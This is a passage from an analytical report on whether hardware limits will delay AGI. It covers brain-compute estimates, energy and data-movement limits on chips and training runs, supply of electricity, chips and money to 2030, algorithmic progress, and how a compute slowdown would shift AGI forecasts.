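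However, good results on hard tasks don't prove general intelligence. A network with fewer than 50 million parameters can beat any human at chess, which people once thought drew on the whole of human intelligence. A honeybee, by comparison, has about a billion synapses. Likewise, success on METR's well-defined tasks doesn't show how well a system would handle long, vague work.

Dettmers made a similar argument about image recognition in 2015, when programs had begun to beat people at naming objects in photographs. He pointed out that he could look at an unfamiliar plant and tell how it grows and how much water it needs without knowing its name. Current models can answer many such questions from a photograph, so the example is less convincing now, but he was right that a program can do well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

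Byrnes thinks the most important remaining gap is in working out how to do an unfamiliar task. He thinks an AI that could match von Neumann would require new ideas, but that a much larger language model might pass an easier test of AGI without them. GPT-5 also scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which suggests another missing ability. A new AI design could supply these abilities on the same chips, so none of this shows that they need a different kind of computer.

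The million-qubit claim starts from the premise that classical computers cannot reach AGI, which is therefore weak under loose definitions. If AGI may make stupid mistakes and only has to solve problems better than people on average, classical systems are already close on many kinds of work, and Chen and his colleagues in San Diego think these systems already qualify. The premise also looks doubtful if AGI has to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, because a hundred chips could supply the computation that most of Carlsmith's estimates say is needed to run such a system.

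The question is still open under Dettmers's strict definition, which allows no silly mistakes. No existing system meets that standard, and Carlsmith's figures can't answer it because he assumes that a powerful enough classical computer could do whatever a brain does.

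## How far classical computing can still grow

A hundred chips or fewer may be enough to run an AGI, but training one could take far more compute than anyone has used. How much developers can get depends partly on physics, which limits how much work a chip can do per joule and how quickly chips can exchange data. It also depends on the supply of factories, power stations and money. New factories can ease the supply limits, but the physical limits will remain until someone invents a different kind of machine.

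### Energy per operation

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Until then it could be in either of two states, so it has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Afterwards it is in one known state and has no entropy. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2, which they do as heat. At temperature T the heat is at least

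E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, which is the Landauer limit.

Nvidia's H100 AI chip does about 10^15 FLOP/s on 700 watts. Each FLOP therefore takes 7 × 10^-13 joules, about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This exaggerates the room for improvement, because one FLOP erases many bits. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and outputs one. Three of the four possible inputs produce a 0, so when the output is 0, the information about which input produced it is lost. A simple circuit for multiplying two 16-bit numbers has about 1,400 gates. If each gate erases one bit, a multiplication needs at least 4 × 10^-18 joules, and the H100 uses about 170,000 times that much per FLOP.

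Ordinary chips will not get near that minimum. A switch that used so little energy would keep flipping by accident, because heat makes its electrons move about. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that reliable switching takes ten to a hundred times more. CMOS is the technology behind practically all of today's processors. They also count the energy for charging the wires between transistors, which probably now exceeds what the transistors themselves use:

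energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Every quantity in the formula is uncertain. For example, chips run at about 0.7 volts today, and future ones might run at anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Because the formula squares the voltage, a drop from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would alone cut the wires' energy use 49-fold. Ho and his co-authors drew each quantity at random from its plausible range many times. Their central estimate is that chips could become about 200 times more efficient than the H100, with a range of about 40 to 1,000 times within one standard deviation.

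AI chips became about 28% more efficient each year between 2010 and 2024, according to *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 analysis by the research institute Epoch AI. At that rate, they would reach the central estimate in about 2044. Older forecasts predicted that chips would hit a limit sooner. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) calculated that the best processors would reach the Landauer limit in under 18 years if efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years. Since 2000, however, each doubling has taken about 2.7 years.

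The central estimate equals about 3 × 10^14 16-bit FLOP per joule. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, as Carlsmith's best guess implies, it does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, and chips could eventually be more efficient. If it does 10^21 FLOP/s, as Dettmers estimates, it does 5 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, which chips of the present kind can't reach. His belief that machines will never match the brain's density therefore depends on his high estimate of the brain's computing speed.

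The efficiency limit also restricts how cheap compute can become. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of electricity for it costs about $3,000. Even if chips were free, compute would become only eleven times cheaper unless chips became more efficient or electricity prices fell.

Their estimate leaves out several kinds of classical hardware that might go further. Optical processors compute with light, analog ones with continuously varying electrical signals, and neuromorphic ones with circuits modelled on firing neurons. Engineers have run small neural networks on working chips of each kind, but no leading AI system depends on them. Reversible computers, which never discard information, would avoid the Landauer limit, and *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* notes that physicists know of no other lower limit on their energy use. Nobody has built a reversible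 processor that could compete with an AI chip, but AMD's Piledriver processor, sold from 2012, used a small part of the idea. It recycled some of the energy in its clock circuit, which reduced the chip's energy use by 24%.

### Memory and smaller transistors

Arithmetic is a small part of a chip's energy use. According to figures Ho and his co-authors collected, a 16-bit FLOP takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), moving a 16-bit number across the chip takes about 10, and fetching one from main memory takes about 80. A chip therefore has to use each number it fetches from memory hundreds of times to keep the fetching from using more energy than the arithmetic.

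Large tables keep the energy used for fetching low because each number is used in many calculations. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes 2 billion FLOP but involves only 3 million numbers, counting the result. That is about 670 FLOP per number, so fetching uses about 0.12 picojoules per FLOP, slightly less than the arithmetic. With tables of 100 by 100, there are only 67 FLOP per number, and fetching uses eight times as much energy as the arithmetic. Fetching also takes more energy per FLOP when developers divide a model among too many chips, because each chip gets a smaller piece.

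Speed is a problem as well as energy. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), John Hennessy, a Stanford computer scientist who has spent his career designing processors, points out that a chip can hide the delay in fetching data by working on many things at once, but not a shortage of bandwidth, the amount of data that memory delivers each second.

Even so, memory hasn't stopped chips from improving. *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, so these have probably improved faster than arithmetic. Dettmers predicted in 2025 that gains from connecting racks of chips would run out in 2026 or 2027, but there was little sign of this by late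 2026.

Shrinking transistors will help less than it used to. On the industry's "3 nanometre" manufacturing process, neighbouring transistor gates are 48 nanometres apart, and the projection in a 2022 industry roadmap is that this will fall only to 38 by 2037. The repeating unit of a silicon crystal is about half a nanometre wide, so the size of atoms, the first limit on Dettmers's list, does not yet stop engineers. But he was right that manufacturing would become harder, and Hennessy notes that the time between chip generations is getting longer.

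Dettmers's claim that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 is harder to accept. Epoch AI found that FLOP per dollar doubles about every two years, a rate that would give an eightfold gain between 2018 and 2024. The two disagree partly because Dettmers leaves out one-off gains such as lower-precision arithmetic.

### How large a training run can get

Dettmers argued in 2020 that adding chips eventually makes training slower. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph worked out how large a training run could be before this happens in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). They used a simplified mathematical model of a transformer and looked for the best way to divide the work among any number of GPUs.

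The first problem is the amount of data that chips have to exchange. Suppose a developer puts copies of the 100-billion-parameter model on many groups of chips and gives each copy some of the text. After each batch of text, the copies have to combine what they learned, and each one receives about 200 billion numbers. Doubling the number of copies halves the text each one processes, but each still receives about 200 billion numbers. Eventually the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. Dividing the layers themselves among chips helps, but then the chips have to exchange their intermediate results.

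Delays set a harder limit. Training on one batch can't start until the model has been updated from the batch before, and within a batch the data goes through the layers in order and then back again. In a hypothetical model with 100 layers, each taking at least 20 microseconds in each direction, a batch takes at least 4 milliseconds. Three months of training can then cover only about 2 billion batches, however many chips are used. Developers can make the batches larger, but beyond a certain size the extra text in each batch improves the model less and less.

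| Size of a three-month run | Multiple of GPT-3 | What happens at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 30,000 | Utilization starts to fall with most current technology |
| 10^30 FLOP | 3 million | Delays start to reduce utilization, even with the fastest links on sale |
| 10^31 FLOP | 30 million | The run can't finish in time |

Better links between chips might allow training runs up to a hundred times larger. After that, developers would need models that learn well from much larger batches or that have fewer, wider layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that both may be difficult. Their analysis leaves out some of the data that real chips move, so the practical limits could be somewhat lower. A very different training method could raise them.

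Developers can draw electricity from several regions for one training run, because the distance between data centres limits the run's size less than one might expect. Epoch AI considered a fibre-optic loop of 11,000 kilometres joining sites across the United States. After each batch, signals must go round the loop twice, which would take 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run could include about 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, this would allow a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, provided that the cables could carry enough data.

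### Testing Dettmers's ceiling

In August 2020, soon after OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, Dettmers set his ceiling of another hundredfold increase. In 2025, xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,700 times as much as GPT-3, in the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of. Epoch AI estimates that the run took the equivalent of 246 million hours on one H100 and cost about $490 million.

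Since his argument was mainly about hardware, the increase has to be split up. GPT-3's chips, Nvidia V100s, had a peak speed of about 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, an eighth of the H100's. Better chips therefore explain a factor of about eight, leaving a factor of about 200 for everything else. Epoch AI has measured the same components across leading models since 2018, and the last column below extends its yearly rates over five years:

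| Source of growth | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 5.6× |
| More chips | 1.69× | 14× |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 8.4× |
| All three together | 3.6× | 640× |

Grok 4 was well above this average trend. Utilization also rose by about 10% a year, though this figure comes from only 22 models.

If Dettmers meant the performance of a single chip, chips have not yet reached his hundredfold ceiling. At 41% a year, they would not reach it until about 2034. But he expected chips to hit their limits within a couple of years, and they kept improving. He was also wrong about what would follow, because developers kept getting gains both from adding chips and from training on them for longer.

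His higher ceiling, which also counted better model designs, was 1,000 to 10,000 times the 2020 level. Grok 4 is already within that range. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion data centre will have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. At 40% utilization, it could do about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, over 40,000 times GPT-3's training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to start falling at about that size, so Hyperion could be an early test of their model.

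The growth has been expensive. According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, the most expensive AI supercomputer in June 2022 had cost about $200 million, and three years later the hardware in xAI's Colossus had cost over $7 billion. Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to higher spending rather than better hardware. This is good evidence for Dettmers's 2025 argument about rising costs.

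### The 2024 forecast

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030 if only one thing at a time were holding it back:

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electricity, drawn from sites across the US | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Delays within and between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

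"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?", a 2024 report from Epoch AI, concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030. It projected that electricity would run short first and chips second.

The electricity estimate started from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, so the whole run drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts. US data centres of every kind were using about 20 gigawatts at the time.

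### Electricity

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The leading AI supercomputer used 13 megawatts in 2019 and 280 in 2025. By 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and had cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has since overtaken it as the largest site.

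That pace can't last long. It would take the record past 10 gigawatts in about 2029. According to the 2024 analysis, a single local network was unlikely to supply that much, because it was close to the expected combined demand of all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the country's largest cluster. Larger runs would have to use several sites.

So far, developers have avoided being held back by the grid. Epoch AI (2025) found that a new transmission line in the US takes about ten years and a new power station waits about five years for a connection, but companies can build a gigawatt data centre in two years or less. Colossus used mobile generators because the local grid couldn't supply it. Developers can afford this because electricity is cheap compared with chips. By the 2024 estimate, paying for its own gas-fired power stations would add only about 20% to a company's hardware costs,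 rising to about 40% by 2030 as chips became cheaper.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip is a processor joined to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. In 2024 factories could print enough processors, but they were short of HBM and of advanced packaging, the step that joins the pieces together. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was raising its packaging capacity that year from about 14,000 wafers a month to at least 33,000, and planned to expand it by 60% a year until 2026. Memory makers had already sold nearly all the HBM they would make until 2026. SK Hynix, the largest of them, expected demand to grow by 60% a year. Epoch AI forecast that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30% to 100% a year.

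Growth has been in the upper part of that range. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If each chip became about 40% faster every year, manufacturers must have been making nearly 80% more chips each year. Growth was about sixfold in 2023. Some evidence suggests that it has slowed a little further since 2024, though this may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

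AI chip production is still growing quickly, though packaging and memory may still be limiting it. Broadcom delivered about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Because the newer TPUs are more powerful, the total computing power delivered doubled.

### Money

Companies were spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by May 2026, and Epoch AI warned that making compute grow much faster would require "dramatic economic changes". In June it calculated that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to borrow, draw on savings or slow down.

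Investors are still willing to pay for computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In an August case study of the company, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

The clearest sign of a shortage in 2026 is that demand for AI output exceeds what existing chips can produce. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. This suggests that the number of chips in working data centres is now the tightest limit, ahead of electricity and money. The 2024 forecast ranked electricity as the tightest limit, but for training runs much larger than any so far, and it could still be right about those.

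### Growth to 2030 and after

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as the supply of new computing power. Developers managed this partly by making training runs about 40% longer each year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, in about 2027. Beyond that, a developer could do better by waiting, then starting a shorter run with newer chips and methods.

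Leading developers have also had room to take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of all AI compute in 2025. If their use quadrupled each year while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, they would use all of it by about 2028. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

If the compute used in the largest training run grew 4.2-fold a year from Grok 4 until mid-2027, then 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, which matches the 2024 forecast. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year from 2029, it would still reach about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, so the forecast doesn't depend much on growth in 2029 and 2030.

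It would be very hard for AI computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030. At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Even if chips become 28% more efficient each year, this growth would almost double the electricity they need annually, to about 150 gigawatts by the start of 2030. US power stations produced an average of 477 gigawatts in total in 2023.

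To sustain current trends in AI computing, spending would have to rise by about 77% a year, even if compute became 41% cheaper each year. US investment in AI data centres and their equipment was 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, so four years of such growth would take it to about 14%. Only AI that brought in enormous revenue could justify that. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the trends can continue until the end of the decade, but lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not.

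Growth of about 2.5-fold a year therefore looks possible until about 2028, but a rate of 1.5-fold to 2-fold a year is more likely by 2030. This agrees with Todd's forecast of a slowdown between 2028 and 2032. Fu hopes for a tenfold gain from using chips better, but that gain would come only once.

After that, growth depends on how long spending can rise faster than the economy. When it no longer can, developers will get more compute mainly because each dollar buys more of it, about 41% more each year on the recent trend. If the electricity supply stops growing too, compute will grow by closer to 28% a year. Both rates are well below what developers are used to, and would give them between 12 and 31 times more compute in a decade. Chips could keep improving at these rates into the 2040s before reaching the efficiency limit that Ho and his co-authors estimate.

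## How much a shortage of compute would delay AGI

By 2030, developers will probably be adding compute more slowly than they do now. AI can also improve through better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. If algorithms keep improving at their present rate, a shortage of chips would delay AGI only a little. But if finding better algorithms also takes a lot of compute, the delay would be much longer.

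### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of AI performance. If a result that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP last year takes 10^24 now, efficiency has tripled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

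The usual estimate of algorithmic progress, which Todd also used, is about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which studied hundreds of models and estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold a year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that

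capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a family differ in size but share the same algorithms. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) a year, or about 6.

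The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50, because k differed between the model families. The first two gave gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but LLaMA 3.1 gave twentyfold. Ho and colleagues trust the last figure less because they could not explain why extra compute seemed to help those models so little.

Their central estimate rises to ninefold if they track the model that made the best use of its compute at each date, even if other models were more capable. This is closer to how fast developers catch up with results someone else has already achieved. Catching up is easier because they know the result is possible and often roughly how to get it, so the slower rate is a better guide to when AGI might arrive.

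### If only compute slows down

If training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year and efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. Suppose AGI needs a thousand times more effective compute than today's best models. Developers would get there in ln(1000) / ln(15) years, or about 2.6. If compute only doubled each year and efficiency still tripled, effective compute would grow sixfold a year and they would need about 3.9 years.

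The slowdown in this example costs about 16 months. The cost is smaller if algorithms improve faster:

| Efficiency gain per year | Years to a thousandfold gain, compute growing 5× | Years to a thousandfold gain, compute growing 2× | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3.4 | 6.3 | 34 months |
| 3× | 2.6 | 3.9 | 16 months |
| 6× | 2.0 | 2.8 | 9 months |
| 10× | 1.8 | 2.3 | 6 months |

The thousandfold requirement is invented, and the delay depends on it too. With efficiency tripling, the same slowdown would delay AGI by five months if AGI needed ten times more effective compute, and by 2.6 years if it needed a million times more. If AGI depends on an idea that more compute would not help anyone find, the slowdown would not delay it.

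On these assumptions, AI would keep improving even if training compute stopped growing. The best models have gained about 0.55 points a year on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, who calculate that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3. A gain as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would then take nearly two years instead of the usual one. But the researchers' estimates for algorithms alone range from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so the same gain could take more than five years.

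GPT-5 looks like an example of progress without more training compute. Epoch AI found that it probably used less than GPT-4.5, yet it scored 0.56 points higher. Much of the recent improvement has come from training models to reason at length before they answer. By one estimate, this helps as much as a tenfold increase in ordinary training compute, although the resulting models are much more expensive to run.

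This doesn't show that OpenAI could have made GPT-5 with less compute overall, because a model's final training run uses only a small part of a developer's compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that experiments and other training took the rest.

### Whether better algorithms need bigger computers

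All these calculations assume that efficiency would improve at the same rate whatever happened to compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing known improvements from a small language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two each, and their gains overlapped. If the separate gains are multiplied, a modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that many language models used before the transformer, but the team measured only 7.9 times. Even after adding estimates for improvements they had not tested, the team could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, far short of 22,000.

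The missing gains seem to appear only when models are large. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the size of training runs in 2023 gives a factor of 352. The other large gain came from changing how developers divide compute between making a model bigger and giving it more text. In 2022, researchers found that developers had been using too little text, and correcting this gave a 3.7-fold gain at the scale of 2023.

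Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale provide 88% of the doublings. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, which one AI chip could do in ten seconds, the gain over those years might be only twentyfold, or about 30% a year.

On this account, part of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute. The transformer dates from 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing as developers trained larger models, and would have stopped growing if they had stopped making models larger. A shortage of compute would also make new algorithms harder to discover, because an algorithm that helps only large models shows little benefit in a small test.

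Suppose algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth. Cutting compute growth from fivefold to twofold a year reduces the number of doublings a year by 57%. Algorithmic efficiency would then grow 1.6-fold a year instead of threefold, and effective compute would grow 3.2-fold. The thousandfold gain would take 5.9 years, so the slowdown would delay it by 3.4 years, compared with 1.3 years if algorithmic progress did not depend on compute.

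The truth probably lies between these cases. The estimate for 2023 extrapolates a long way, from models with at most 29 million parameters. The team did not test improvements in training data or anything invented after 2023. The study behind the threefold estimate also looked for gains of this kind and found them negligible, but it relied on published results and ran no new experiments.

A long shortage would also give researchers more reason to look for methods that work well on small budgets, as university laboratories already do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithms favour large models partly because companies expected to train large models. Researchers might find many methods that suit small budgets, since the best-funded companies have had little reason to look for them.

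### Researchers and experiments

A company short of compute could hire more researchers, or use AI systems as researchers, to design better experiments and avoid useless ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

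They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much a company changes its mix of compute and staff when their relative prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. Compute and researchers can largely replace each other when the elasticity is above 1, but a shortage of either holds back research when it is below 1. At zero, neither can make up for the other at all.

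Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 with one version of their model and −0.10 with the other, so the two versions give opposite answers. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the −0.10 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two versions disagree because they use different prices. The first uses the price of raw compute, which fell sharply compared with wages. Companies bought far more compute per employee as it became cheaper, which suggests that they were replacing people with it. The second uses the price of an experiment as large as the training of a leading model. Suppose, for illustration, that compute becomes ten times cheaper but training a leading model takes a thousand times more of it. A full-scale experiment then costs a hundred times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute even as such experiments became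 more expensive, which suggests that they had no good substitute for it.

Which version is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues favour the second, because the benefits of some of the most valuable improvements appear only in large models. But developers run many small experiments and extrapolate from the results, and better researchers could presumably extrapolate more accurately.

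The data are too weak to decide the matter. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's compute suggests a very different ratio. When they calculated computing prices differently, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line.

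### Longer tasks, later dates

METR's measure of task length can help estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress. Between 2019 and 2025, the length of software task that the best AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examined how slower growth in compute would affect this trend.

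Their model assumes that task length depends on effective compute, and that progress in algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments. Since task length and compute both grew at steady rates in the past, it follows that

future growth in task length = future compute growth × (past growth in task length / past compute growth)

with growth measured in doublings per year. If compute doubles half as often, so does task length. Going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks, at 167 working hours a month, takes about 7.4 doublings. At seven months each, that is 4.3 years. At fourteen months each, it is 8.6.

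The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, four years later than if the old trend continued, and an 80% success rate seven years later than on that trend. The delays are longer for harder goals because developers reach more of the easier ones before the slowdown.

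Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models. Within each family, task length rose fairly steadily, by a little under threefold for every tenfold increase in compute. The gains showed signs of shrinking in the largest models. If they do shrink, AI would reach one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

These delays are long because the model assumes that progress in algorithms depends only on experimental compute. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute would still reduce the growth of task length by about 45%. But the model rules out AI systems doing the research and making up for missing compute with better ideas.

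The dates also start from a trend that now looks too slow. METR's doubling time may have fallen to about four months in 2024. Claude Mythos Preview had reached 16-hour tasks by May 2026, and one-month tasks are 3.4 doublings beyond that. AI would reach them around the middle of 2028 if each doubling took seven months, or the middle of 2027 if each took four. Either way, AI would pass this milestone before a slowdown starting in 2028 had much effect.

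METR's measurements can't show which rate is right. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a minimum. Later models could improve a great deal without the measurements showing how much. Completing a one-month software task is also a much narrower goal than AGI.

### AI that does AI research

If AI systems can improve algorithms by themselves, a shortage of chips might matter much less. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much AI would have to help for progress to become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same.

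Epoch AI combines a model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On past trends, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. In recent years, companies' research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Progress would therefore sustain itself if a 7-point improvement in AI tripled research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

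Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Staff at Anthropic reported in 2026 that its AI made them four times as productive, while in early 2025 there was no clear evidence of any gain. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points over roughly that period, so the gain works out to 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, a 7-point improvement would not quite double research effort, so progress would gradually slow without more people or chips.

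The fourfold figure is probably too high because people tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them. The true effect may be well below 9%, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold, and says the evidence is mixed on whether compute would be an obstacle.

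AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a shortage, a developer that uses chips to run AI researchers has fewer left for experiments, training and customers.

Spending more on AI agents to do research may not achieve much either. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars per attempt. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

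Some models of AI-led progress can't be used to predict what a shortage would do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, analyses when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. If AI does reach that point, forecasts like Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's will overstate the delay. Until then, they are a reasonable warning about how much progress has depended on compute.

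### Current forecasts and what they count as AGI

Published forecasts often disagree because they predict different things, and only some of them calculate anything from hardware:

| Forecast | What it predicts | When | How it treats hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without help | 60% by the end of 2028 | Personal estimate |
| Todd, 2025 | AI that matches people at most knowledge work | About even odds by around 2030 | Uses compute trends to inform a judgement |
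| Cotra's model with newer growth rates, 2026 | AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution | 2030 | Calculates the date from compute |
| *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* | AI that can replace people cost-effectively in over 95% of economic activity | Unlikely before the end of 2028, possibly after 2035 | Names chip production as a limit |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | AI that does nearly all work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less | 0.4% by 2043 | Calculates part of the probability from hardware |

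Clark's forecast could come true without AGI in this report's sense, because an AI that builds its successor might still be poor at other kinds of work. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the end of 2024, sets a much higher standard for AGI. Its author expected AGI to need several breakthroughs as important as reasoning models, for instance in learning continuously from experience. More chips might help researchers make these breakthroughs, but the essay doesn't base its dates on the number of chips.

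The two forecasts that rely most on hardware calculations are also the furthest apart, but modelling hardware explicitly makes it easier to see why they disagree. Cotra's updated model assumes that effective compute keeps growing at its recent rate, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combine a high estimate of the brain's compute with a much stricter definition of AGI.

A slowdown in compute growth should directly push back the date from Cotra's model but have little effect on the chance of AGI before 2028, because developers have already ordered or started building many of the chips and data centres they will use by then. It would mainly affect the forecasts of people who expect AGI in the 2030s and think it still needs far more effective compute.

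### What the quantum claim does to a forecast

Someone who isn't sure whether AGI needs a quantum computer can include that doubt in a forecast. If q is the probability that it does, the chance of AGI by a given year is

(1 − q) × (chance if classical computers are enough) + q × (chance if AGI needs a quantum computer)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI needs a quantum computer. They give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year if it doesn't need one, and a 1% chance if it does, because someone would then have to build the machine and find the right algorithms for it. Their overall probability of AGI by that year is 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 47.6%.

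A 5% probability therefore lowers the forecast by only about 2.5 percentage points. If the chance of AGI on classical computers is rising by five points a year at that time, the date by which AGI is 50% likely moves back about six months.

The more confident a forecaster is that AGI needs a quantum computer, the more the total falls. At 20% confidence, it falls to about 40%. At 41%, the figure from the earlier four-step example, it falls to about 30%. The forecaster would have to be slightly more than 50% confident to halve the original forecast.

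A forecaster whose 50% already allows for the possibility that classical chips will never be good enough should not subtract more for quantum computing, because that would count the same doubt twice. At 5%, the quantum claim matters less than the dependence of algorithms on compute, which added about two years to the delay in the thousandfold example.
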